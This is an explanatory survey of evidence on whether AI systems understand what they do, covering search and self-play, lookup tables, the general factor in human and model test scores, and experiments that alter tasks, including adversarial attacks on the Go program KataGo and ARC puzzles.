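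But AlphaGo Zero also learned from its searches. It began with only the rules and played against itself, and its developers trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Cunningham notes that in this kind of self-play the computer learns from who wins the game rather than by imitating people.

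*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* shows that a network can learn much of what a chess program works out by search. The researchers trained networks on 15 billion evaluations of moves and positions from Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search. Chess games soon reach positions that nobody has seen before, so memorising the evaluations would not have helped much. The largest networks learned to judge moves in new positions quite accurately without explicit search. Their judgment was more like a player's feel for the position than Stockfish's calculation, although researchers have found blind spots in even superhuman Go programs.

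### Many attempts and a few winners

In March 2026 Tao told Patel that AI systems can "buy scale, and you just pick the winners". He put the success rate at 1% or 2%, which would yield 10 to 20 solutions from 1,000 open problems.

Trying many ideas helps only if there is a way to tell which ones are right. Tao gave Patel an example from astronomy. Johann Bode had a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun that fitted the six known planets if one was missing between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers then discovered Uranus, which fitted the rule, and Ceres, which was in the gap. But Neptune was far from where the rule put it, and the earlier successes turned out to be a fluke. Someone who tries thousands of rules on six planets will find plenty that fit. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject the flukes, which is one reason scale has worked so well there.

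Success rates have risen since March, though each study used different problems. In May, Chaudhuri (2026) reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that an AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9%). Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 Erdős problems that Bloom picked for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none.

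In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its system. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. It puts the company's success rate in a previous announcement at 45%. Astra averaged 14% across four evaluators on *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a test of 82 open problems in the theoretical sciences. At 6% and 14%, a thousand problems would yield about 60 and 140 solutions respectively.

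None of these rates, not even 1%, comes from random guessing. If a proof has 100 steps and ten plausible options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a system that guessed at random would never finish. Scale amplifies a system's existing ability to choose promising steps. That ability seems to come partly from existing work. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) found that AI systems did best on problems that resembled results in the literature, though some of their arguments were new.

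### The look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. He plays brilliantly and doesn't need to understand chess to do it.

Block also imagined a machine that does the same for conversation. A large team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that starts that way and replies with the next line. It could chat as well as any person, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

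Drew McDermott replies in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that nobody needs to have written the conversations. If a computer model of a mind is possible, another program could convert it into an enormous table. The table would be a faster version of an intelligent program, and it would be less obvious that it lacked intelligence. McDermott may be right, but then the work of understanding went into the program that was converted into the table.

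Neither version could exist. A table with one entry for every 100-token prompt, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would need 50,000¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, but even if only ten continuations made sense at each point, the table would still need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and every further token would multiply that by ten.

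Block made a similar estimate, of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, but did not see it as a problem. He wanted to show that intelligent behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, which only requires that such a machine be conceivable. He admitted that tricks for saving memory only postpone the explosion in size.

A lookup table is practical when the range of tasks is small enough. Chess programmers have built one that gives the correct outcome for every position with seven pieces or fewer. A simple program may also be enough for a short conversation. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words such as "father" and replying with stock phrases. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

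A system can't handle an open-ended range of inputs by storing a separate answer for each one. A language model with a trillion parameters can respond sensibly to prompts much longer than 100 tokens, and there are far more possible prompts of that length than parameters. The model must therefore be reusing patterns, deep or shallow, that many prompts share.

### Which routes lead past human understanding

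Averaging and pooling can make a system perform better than any individual, but mostly by using what people already know collectively. In principle, a large enough group of experts who talked to one another could perform as well. Searching for the options that a learned judgment rates highest improves results only as far as that judgment is reliable.

A system that searches and learns from the results can discover things that no person knew. Nobody taught AlphaGo Zero how to play well. The seven-piece chess endgame table contains wins that take more than 500 moves, which no grandmaster had found. Those wins were found by working through every case, so new knowledge doesn't have to involve any understanding. AlphaGo Zero could not work through every case, because Go has far too many positions. Its network had to learn something that carried over from one position to another, and some of that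 may be a better understanding of Go than any person has.

Combining known ideas can also produce something new if there is a reliable way to check the result. One of OpenAI's October proofs shows that the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. Lean has confirmed the proof. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers that mathematicians have yet to understand. If he is right, the systems have already done more than combine what people knew.

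Each of these discoveries could be checked by a test that doesn't depend on human opinion. The rules of Go determine who won, and a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. Measurements can serve as the test in science, though they are often slower. When people's judgment is the only test, as it largely is for whether a sentence means what its author intended, a system can become more consistent than any one reader, but there is no truth separate from that judgment for it to discover.

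## What test scores show about general ability in people and in models

A trick that works on one test will often fail on the next, so high scores on many different tests look like better evidence of understanding than a high score on one. Psychologists have compared people's scores across tests for more than a century. Researchers now apply the same statistical methods to language models, and some results appear to show a general ability even stronger than the human one.

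### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and negative if people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

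Spearman proposed that a single general ability, g, explained the pattern. Statisticians look for g by calculating the first principal component, the weighted average of test scores that captures the most variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ). This component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

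If k tests all correlate with one another at the same r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

We can show why by rescaling each test to have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance k. The sum of the k scores then has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because each test contributes 1 and each pair of tests contributes 2r. The squares of a component's weights must add up to 1, so we divide the sum by √k, which divides its variance by k. The component therefore has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)r, out of a total of k. For ten tests at r = 0.47, its share is 5.23/10, or 52%, which is in the middle of the human range.

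The pattern is very well established, but its cause is not. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern could arise without any general ability, if each test draws on a sample from a large set of small skills. If there are 100 unrelated skills and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random, two tests will share about 25 skills. That is half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. In a more recent theory, abilities help one another grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier.

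Krakauer separates g as a statistical regularity in test scores from g as a single capacity that explains the regularity. Employers don't need to know what causes the regularity to use it to predict job performance. A general factor in models' test scores would likewise not show that the models have one general ability.

### Skill without understanding in people

Even in people, how well someone does a task can differ from how well they understand it. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) asked people to control simple simulated systems, including a sugar factory. The player sets the number of workers, sees how much sugar the factory makes, and tries to reach a target output. The hidden rule is that output, in thousands of tons, is twice the workforce, in hundreds, minus the previous output, plus or minus a small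 random amount. If the factory last made 6,000 tons, 700 workers will make about 8,000. If the player keeps 700 workers, the next output will fall back to about 6,000.

With practice, people got significantly better at controlling the systems but not at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. A review by Dienes and Berry (1997) describes a similar result for artificial grammars, where people learn to tell which strings of symbols follow the rules without being able to state the rules fully.

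Part of the sugar-factory result may have a simpler explanation. Someone who quickly reaches the target and stays there sees few other situations, so they have little basis for answering questionnaire items about those. They may also have a good model that they can't put into words, which Queloz and Beckmann would count as understanding. Either way, a supervisor who relied on the questionnaire would have misjudged who could run the factory.

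Physics students show the more worrying kind of gap. Kim and Pak (2002) stated their finding about Korean students in their paper's title, *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*. A common misconception is that a ball thrown upwards keeps rising because an upward force still acts on it. A student can believe this and still calculate correctly that a ball thrown at 10 metres per second rises about 5 metres, because the formula needs only the speed and the strength of gravity. The student would get full marks on an exam made up of such calculations.

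The sugar-factory players could do more than they could explain, and the students solved familiar problems correctly, which hid a mistake in their understanding. Either could be true of a language model that scores well.

### A stronger general factor in models

Ilić and Gignac treated language models like people taking a set of tests. They removed near-duplicates from a public collection of 3,862 models, leaving 591. They then compared the models' scores on twelve tests covering school mathematics, history, health, ethics and common sense. One question describes a dog trying to avoid a bath and asks what its owner is most likely to do next.

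Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average r of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The formula gives 75% for twelve tests with that average correlation. The reported figure is lower because it comes from factor analysis, which excludes measurement error and variance unique to each test, and because a second factor accounted for some of the variance shared by the reading and knowledge tests.

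*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed newer and harder tests, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten tests.

Test length and format each explain part of the gap between these figures and the human ones. Models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions, and long tests contain less random error, which otherwise weakens correlations. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also all in text, and people's scores correlate more strongly across verbal tests (0.55 to 0.60) than across more varied ones.

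Ilić and Gignac chose the name "artificial general ability" because they did not want to assume that the factor was intelligence. The factor could instead be achievement, meaning skill and knowledge that a system has already acquired. A French exam measures achievement, while an unfamiliar kind of puzzle is closer to a test of intelligence. They credit the case for achievement to Gignac and Eva Szodorai, who argued in an earlier paper that an intelligence test has to be new to whoever takes it. It is hard to know what is new to a model trained on much of the internet.

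The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a way around this in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy!. Experts would write new intelligence tests for computers, and in the harder version nobody could supply data or adjust the program after seeing the tests. Ilić and Gignac think language models may meet this standard to some extent, since developers are not supposed to train them on the tests. But they point out that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases, and they leave the question open.

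### Why models' scores rise together

Spearman's test-takers were people living at the same time, but a collection of models usually spans several years of rapid progress. That progress alone can produce a strong general factor. Suppose four early models take two tests and score 10 and 10, 10 and 30, 30 and 10, and 30 and 30. The correlation between the tests is 0. Four later models score 60 points higher on both tests with the same spread, so the correlation among them is also 0. Across all eight models, however, it is 0.90. If four tests all correlated with one another this strongly, the first principal component would account for more than 92% of the variance, even if the tests were uncorrelated within each generation.

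Shoe size and reading ability would also be correlated in a primary school, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Krakauer estimated how much progress over time matters for models by subtracting the average rate of improvement from each test's scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 93% to 81% on four tests and from 90% to 77% on five. Progress over time had inflated the general factor, but most of it remained after this adjustment.

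Shared training data could explain some of the rest. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and those trained on more of it would score higher across subjects, whether they understood it or memorised it. Developers also know which tests their customers look at, and a company that works hard on one of them is likely to work on the others. If test questions leak into the training text, scores can rise on many tests at once without any gain in ability.

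Differences in model size also account for part of the correlation between scores on different tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, from spotting sarcasm to evaluating logical formulas. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48, close to the usual human figure, after Kearns removed the part of each score predictable from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). But larger models may really be more able, so adjusting for size could remove some genuine ability, just as adjusting pupils' marks for years of schooling would remove some of what they had learned.

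Kearns also found that, for the same models and answers, the leading factor's strength depends on how the scores are scaled. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that all the factors together explained. After a transformation that allows for lucky guesses and for slower improvement near the bottom and top of the scale, two factors accounted for 41% and 37%.

### A rise and perhaps a fall

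Krakauer collected scores on 14 tests for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though fewer than half of the possible scores were available. To see whether the general factor had changed, he grouped the models into four periods and compared them on four tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share predicted by the formula | First component's actual share |
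|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | about 92% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

In the second period, for example, the formula gives (1 + 3 × 0.90)/4, or about 92%. It underestimates the last share because the correlations in that period were far from equal, and the first component can give more weight to the tests that correlate most strongly.

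Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 most laboratories were all using larger networks and more data, which improved everything at once. Then they began to specialise. The last period starts with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. These did especially well on difficult mathematics and science, but not as well on tests of recall.

This is plausible, but the figure of 64% rests on only four models. Four models with unrelated scores on four tests would typically produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance by chance. Krakauer says the sample is too small for a significance test. Even if the figure is accurate, an average correlation of 0.43 is about what psychologists find in people, so it would hardly show that models had stopped being general in Spearman's sense.

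The drop from 92% to 80% is supported by more evidence, though still only fifteen models. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain it, because models within a period appeared close together. But the second period lasted thirteen months and the third only six, and scores on the competition mathematics test were rising by about 34 points a year, so the longer period allowed more of the inflation shown in the example of the eight models. Some of the tests were also getting too easy. Once most models score around 90%, the remaining differences are small and partly random, which lowers the correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

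Krakauer also looked for specialisation apart from the general factor. After he removed the first component from five tests, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models trade one ability off against another. But the first component was nearly a plain average of the five scores. Subtracting an average from five numbers leaves remainders that add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. If the remainders for the five tests have equal variance, their average correlation must be −1/4. We should therefore expect a result of about −0.24 whether or not there is any trade-off.

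The pattern across pairs of tests is more informative than the average correlation. Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate-level science (r = 0.59), as did scores in school mathematics with scores in programming (r = 0.53). This suggests that models, like people, differ in their relative strengths.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

Unlike height, mathematical ability cannot be measured directly. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is supposed to measure. Kearns describes two checks: tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with geography tests as with other mathematics tests, it may be measuring a general skill at taking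 tests.

The data from Ilić and Gignac do poorly on the second check. The researchers expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, but a four-factor model did not fit. Scores on a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions correlated at 0.86 with scores on health knowledge, but only at 0.73 and 0.63 with scores on two other sets of mathematics questions. Those two sets had only 29 and 41 questions, so random error explains some of the difference. Still, it would be hard to tell from these correlations alone which tests were about mathematics.

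A test can also be valid for people but measure something else in a model, as may be true of the bar exam. Tests designed for people rely on unstated assumptions about them. A vocabulary test can use just 40 words because hardly anyone learns only those 40, and a history exam can repeat a question from ten years ago because few candidates will have seen it. These assumptions aren't safe for a model, which may have been trained on the test's questions and answers.

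Haznitrama and colleagues found a clear example with a memory test that psychologists give to people. The player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without wasting moves on boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1. When the researchers showed them a record of their earlier moves, they scored 0.98, so most of their mistakes had come from forgetting.

Language models had the record throughout the test, and the strongest ones made few or no mistakes when the researchers described the boxes in words. With pictures alone, several models scored close to zero on the harder version. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.63 with pictures and 0.99 with pictures and a text description, though the text added no new information about where the tokens could be. A person who scores low on this test has usually forgotten something, but a model may score low because it has trouble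 using a picture, which calls for a different remedy.

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tasks were hardest for people and for models. Any two people tended to agree, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, matched people this closely. For the other eight, the correlation was close to zero or negative, so the versions that were harder for people did not tend to be harder for these models. Both exceptions were among the strongest models, so the mismatch may shrink as systems improve, although ten models are too few to show a trend.

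### What the scores can show about breadth and depth

A general factor is some evidence of breadth. If a model outperforms its rivals on history and programming, it will probably outperform them on law too. At r = 0.73, knowing a model's score on one test reduces the typical error in predicting its score on another by about a third. This correlation is hard to explain if each success depends on a separate trick, and it fits the earlier point that a system with limited memory has to reuse patterns across tasks.

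The evidence covers only the kinds of test in the analysis. Haznitrama and colleagues' three psychological tests, taken together, correlated strongly with standard tests of models (r = 0.86). But one of the three, a set of picture puzzles of a kind long used to measure reasoning in people, had almost no correlation with the standard tests (r = 0.09). A factor drawn mainly from text may not extend to pictures, let alone to work such as running a hospital ward.

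Correlations also don't measure how high the scores are. Suppose three models score 30%, 60% and 90% on an easy test and 1%, 2% and 3% on a hard one. The correlation is 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variance, but the best model still gets 97% of the hard questions wrong. Similarly, the average model in Ilić and Gignac's data solved only 18% of the school mathematics word problems, yet scores on those problems correlated with every other test at 0.58 or more. A strong general factor can therefore appear among models with very little depth. It could also weaken as models get deeper, which may have happened when reasoning models arrived.

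High scores on hard questions are better evidence of depth than any correlation, but, as with Kim and Pak's students, solving a thousand problems of a familiar type doesn't show what someone would do with an unfamiliar one. To find out, researchers have to change the problems, or ask test-takers to use a concept as well as define it, and compare the results. Reanalyzing existing scores can't replace that, because they record which answers were right but not how the model arrived at them.

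The general factor describes differences between models, but a supervisor usually has one model and needs to know which of its answers to distrust. Studying the factor would not reveal a blind spot shared by every model in a collection, because the blind spot would lower all their scores equally and leave the correlations unchanged.

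## Experiments that change the task to see what was learned

A pupil who understands addition can add pears as easily as apples. Researchers use the same idea to find out how a model gets its answers. They change a task but keep its underlying structure, or ask for something new that follows from that structure. A model that relies on the structure should still succeed, while one that relies on a surface feature should fail once that feature is gone.

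### From brittleness to a lack of understanding

A system is brittle if it fails after a change that should not matter to someone who understands the task. Mitchell and David Krakauer wrote in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023) that AI researchers had long treated brittleness as a key sign that their systems did not understand.

In a typical case, the task was to read a claim and a reason for it, then pick which of two statements connects them. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 77%, three points below the average untrained person. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao noticed that words such as "not" often indicated the correct answer. After they added reworded items that made these clues useless, BERT did no better than guessing. BERT could have earned its original score by understanding the arguments or by relying on words such as "not",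 but only reliance on those words explains the drop.

Failing an altered task is weaker evidence of a shortcut if people who understand the task often fail it too. Suppose people who understand fail 10% of the altered items, and people who rely on a shortcut fail 60%. One failure then multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 6. If the change also makes the items harder, so that 40% of people who understand fail them while the shortcut group's rate stays at 60%, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

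People often fail altered problems. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the player says which ones to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that none of their students solved a version like this, but nearly three quarters solved one that had the same logic and asked who was old enough to drink beer. The students presumably understood the word "if" but applied it better to familiar material, and the same could be true of a model. Mitchell, writing in The Yale Review, recommends the careful control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals, who also sometimes get things right for the wrong reasons.

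The simplest change is to use problems too recent for the model to have seen. Mitchell mentions that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100, which is the same sum as 25 + 56 = 81 in base 10. GPT-4 and the other models did substantially worse than in base 10, though usually better than chance. So they had learned something that carried over to the new rules, but much of their skill was tied to the usual version of the task.

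The kiwi problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Apple researchers. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 65 percentage points, the largest drop in the study. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, fell by only 17.5 points. Later systems have also solved research problems whose answers had never appeared online, which they could not have done by reciting school mathematics. These older tests are therefore more useful as a record of how earlier models failed than as a guide to current models.

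### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law of gravity.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. The network predicted orbits almost perfectly in solar systems that were not in its training data, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

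Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions of the others were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers to find out what law the network's predictions followed. The program found a different law for each of five samples. One was

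F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which makes no physical sense. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Part of this test may be unfair, because the network had almost no way to learn a planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. A planet twice as heavy would follow nearly the same orbit, but the force on it would be twice as large. The only trace of a planet's own mass is a slight wobble in its sun, and the wobble that Jupiter gives our Sun is about a third of the width of the grid squares in which the researchers recorded positions. The network did have the distances, though, and three of the five laws left distance out. The mass problem also matters less in the first test, which always used the same few planets.

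Another possible explanation is the network's design. Vafa and colleagues note that an earlier team recovered Newton's law from orbital data using another kind of neural network, with a structure modified for the purpose. So some networks can find the law, but this one learned to predict well without finding it.

The researchers used Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, to see more clearly what such networks learn instead. They trained networks to predict moves, then gave every position a random label of 0 or 1 and showed each network a few of the labels. A network that keeps track of the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 0.70. An untrained copy scored 0.71, so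 training on 20 million games had not helped. Training did help four other types of network, but they scored only 0.56 to 0.68.

When the researchers asked the networks for the board itself, they often drew it incorrectly, but with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict a legal move. The detective-story argument has the same weakness, because training gives a system little reason to learn structure that barely affects its predictions.

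These networks were trained only on orbits or only on games. A language model with a trillion parameters is about nine thousand times larger than the orbit network, and its training data includes thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law. The orbit experiment shows that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the underlying law, so Sutskever's argument fails as a general rule. But it doesn't show what a large language model has learned, which researchers have to test directly.

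### Defining a concept and misapplying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The title refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines of a poem rhyme. It then filled in a missing line with a word that did not rhyme, and recognised afterwards that it did not.

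Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test a person's understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A keystone works for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways that people do. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it passes the keystone but still misunderstands the concept.

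They used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts in literature, game theory and psychology. Models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined:

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme) | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
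| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time, which suggests that it had no stable understanding of the concepts, not even a mistaken one. The answers of OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, conflicted less than 2% of the time.

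It is less clear that people would have done better. The researchers give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people on the same questions. Some of the questions were also matters of judgment, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. And plenty of people can define something they can't use, like a student who recites the definition of iambic pentameter and then writes a line that doesn't scan. If a correct definition doesn't reliably show understanding in people either, then failing to apply one is a common human mistake. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring several correct uses of a concept before counting it as understood. Models that passed this stricter test did only slightly better on further questions.

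A second, automatic procedure gave a worse result for some of the same models. Each model answered an exam question, wrote related questions, answered them and graded those answers in a separate conversation. The answers and grades conflicted about 31% of the time on average, and about 33% of the time for o3-mini, which had been very consistent about rhymes and games. But occasional mistakes in answering or grading also produce conflicts. If a model gets 15% of the answers wrong and independently makes mistakes in 15% of the grades, the two will conflict in 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%, of cases.

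The results matter in practice for supervisors because a correct explanation from one of these models was poor evidence that its next piece of work would follow that explanation. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and o3-mini's consistency suggests that reasoning models may already have been improving.

### Losing to amateurs at Go

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes another program trained solely to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, despite playing Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it.

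A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the ring, and losing that many stones usually loses the game. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

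KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defense and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defenses stopped the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

We learn more from the failed repairs than from the original defeat. A person who loses to this trick once or twice will see what a ring and a straight line of stones have in common and watch out for both. The repaired programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings, so they stayed vulnerable to others.

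This result can be overstated. Attackers could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which nobody has been able to do with a person. Human vision also has flaws, which optical illusions exploit, and people still see an illusion after someone has explained it. The Go positions that expose KataGo's flaw rarely come up unless an opponent aims for them, so the flaw makes almost no difference to someone who uses KataGo to study the game. A similar flaw would matter much more in a program that screens payments for fraud, because criminals would look for it and use it every time.

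The case also only weakly supports the idea that deep human understanding catches a machine's mistakes, because a computer found the flaw and people learned to exploit it afterwards.

### Right answers by the wrong rule

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet created ARC, a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The player works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old ones shouldn't help.

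A correct grid doesn't prove that the player found the intended rule. Suppose the intended rule is to delete whatever is inside a box. If that object is also the smallest in every example, "delete the smallest object" will give the same answers. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by asking models and people to state the rule as well as solve the puzzle. The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but the rules they stated captured the intended idea much less often than people's did.

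When the models were given pictures of the grids instead of text, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of the rules they stated were right, and they had trouble applying them. Scoring only the finished grids would have overrated the models on text and underrated them on pictures. This conclusion assumes that the models used the rules they stated, which is doubtful because explanations and actions often didn't match in Chacón Sartori's experiments.

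### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that static puzzles, even carefully designed ones, can also lose their value as developers build training data aimed at them. Leading models now score 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and up to 95.8% on the harder second version, according to *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network of just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, can score 36% on the second version.

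The third version, released in March 2026, has 135 original games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and each level builds on the one before. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the human baseline, which is the median for people who completed that level. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

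Models did terribly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The foundation also reviewed 160 recordings of their games to see what went wrong. The models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves trying controls from those games that the new ones didn't have.

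In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions using a false theory, that a click teleported its character to the place it had clicked. The level happened to be forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. This fits the brittleness inference, which predicts that a model that succeeds by luck will fail as soon as the structure matters. Opus tended to settle on a simple but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 mentioned the right idea among many others and did not commit to it.

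### When the test gets in the way

A low score can also come from how researchers run a test. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple paper that shares several authors with *GSM-Symbolic*, argued that reasoning models break down on long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Solving it takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, or 32,767 for 15 discs. Alex Lawsen replied that a model may know the method and still run out of room to write down every move. When asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could solve the 15-disc version. This is only a partial defence, because the program is in many textbooks and a model could have memorised it. But few people could write out 32,767 moves without a slip, and a model's failure to do so is no evidence that it doesn't understand them.

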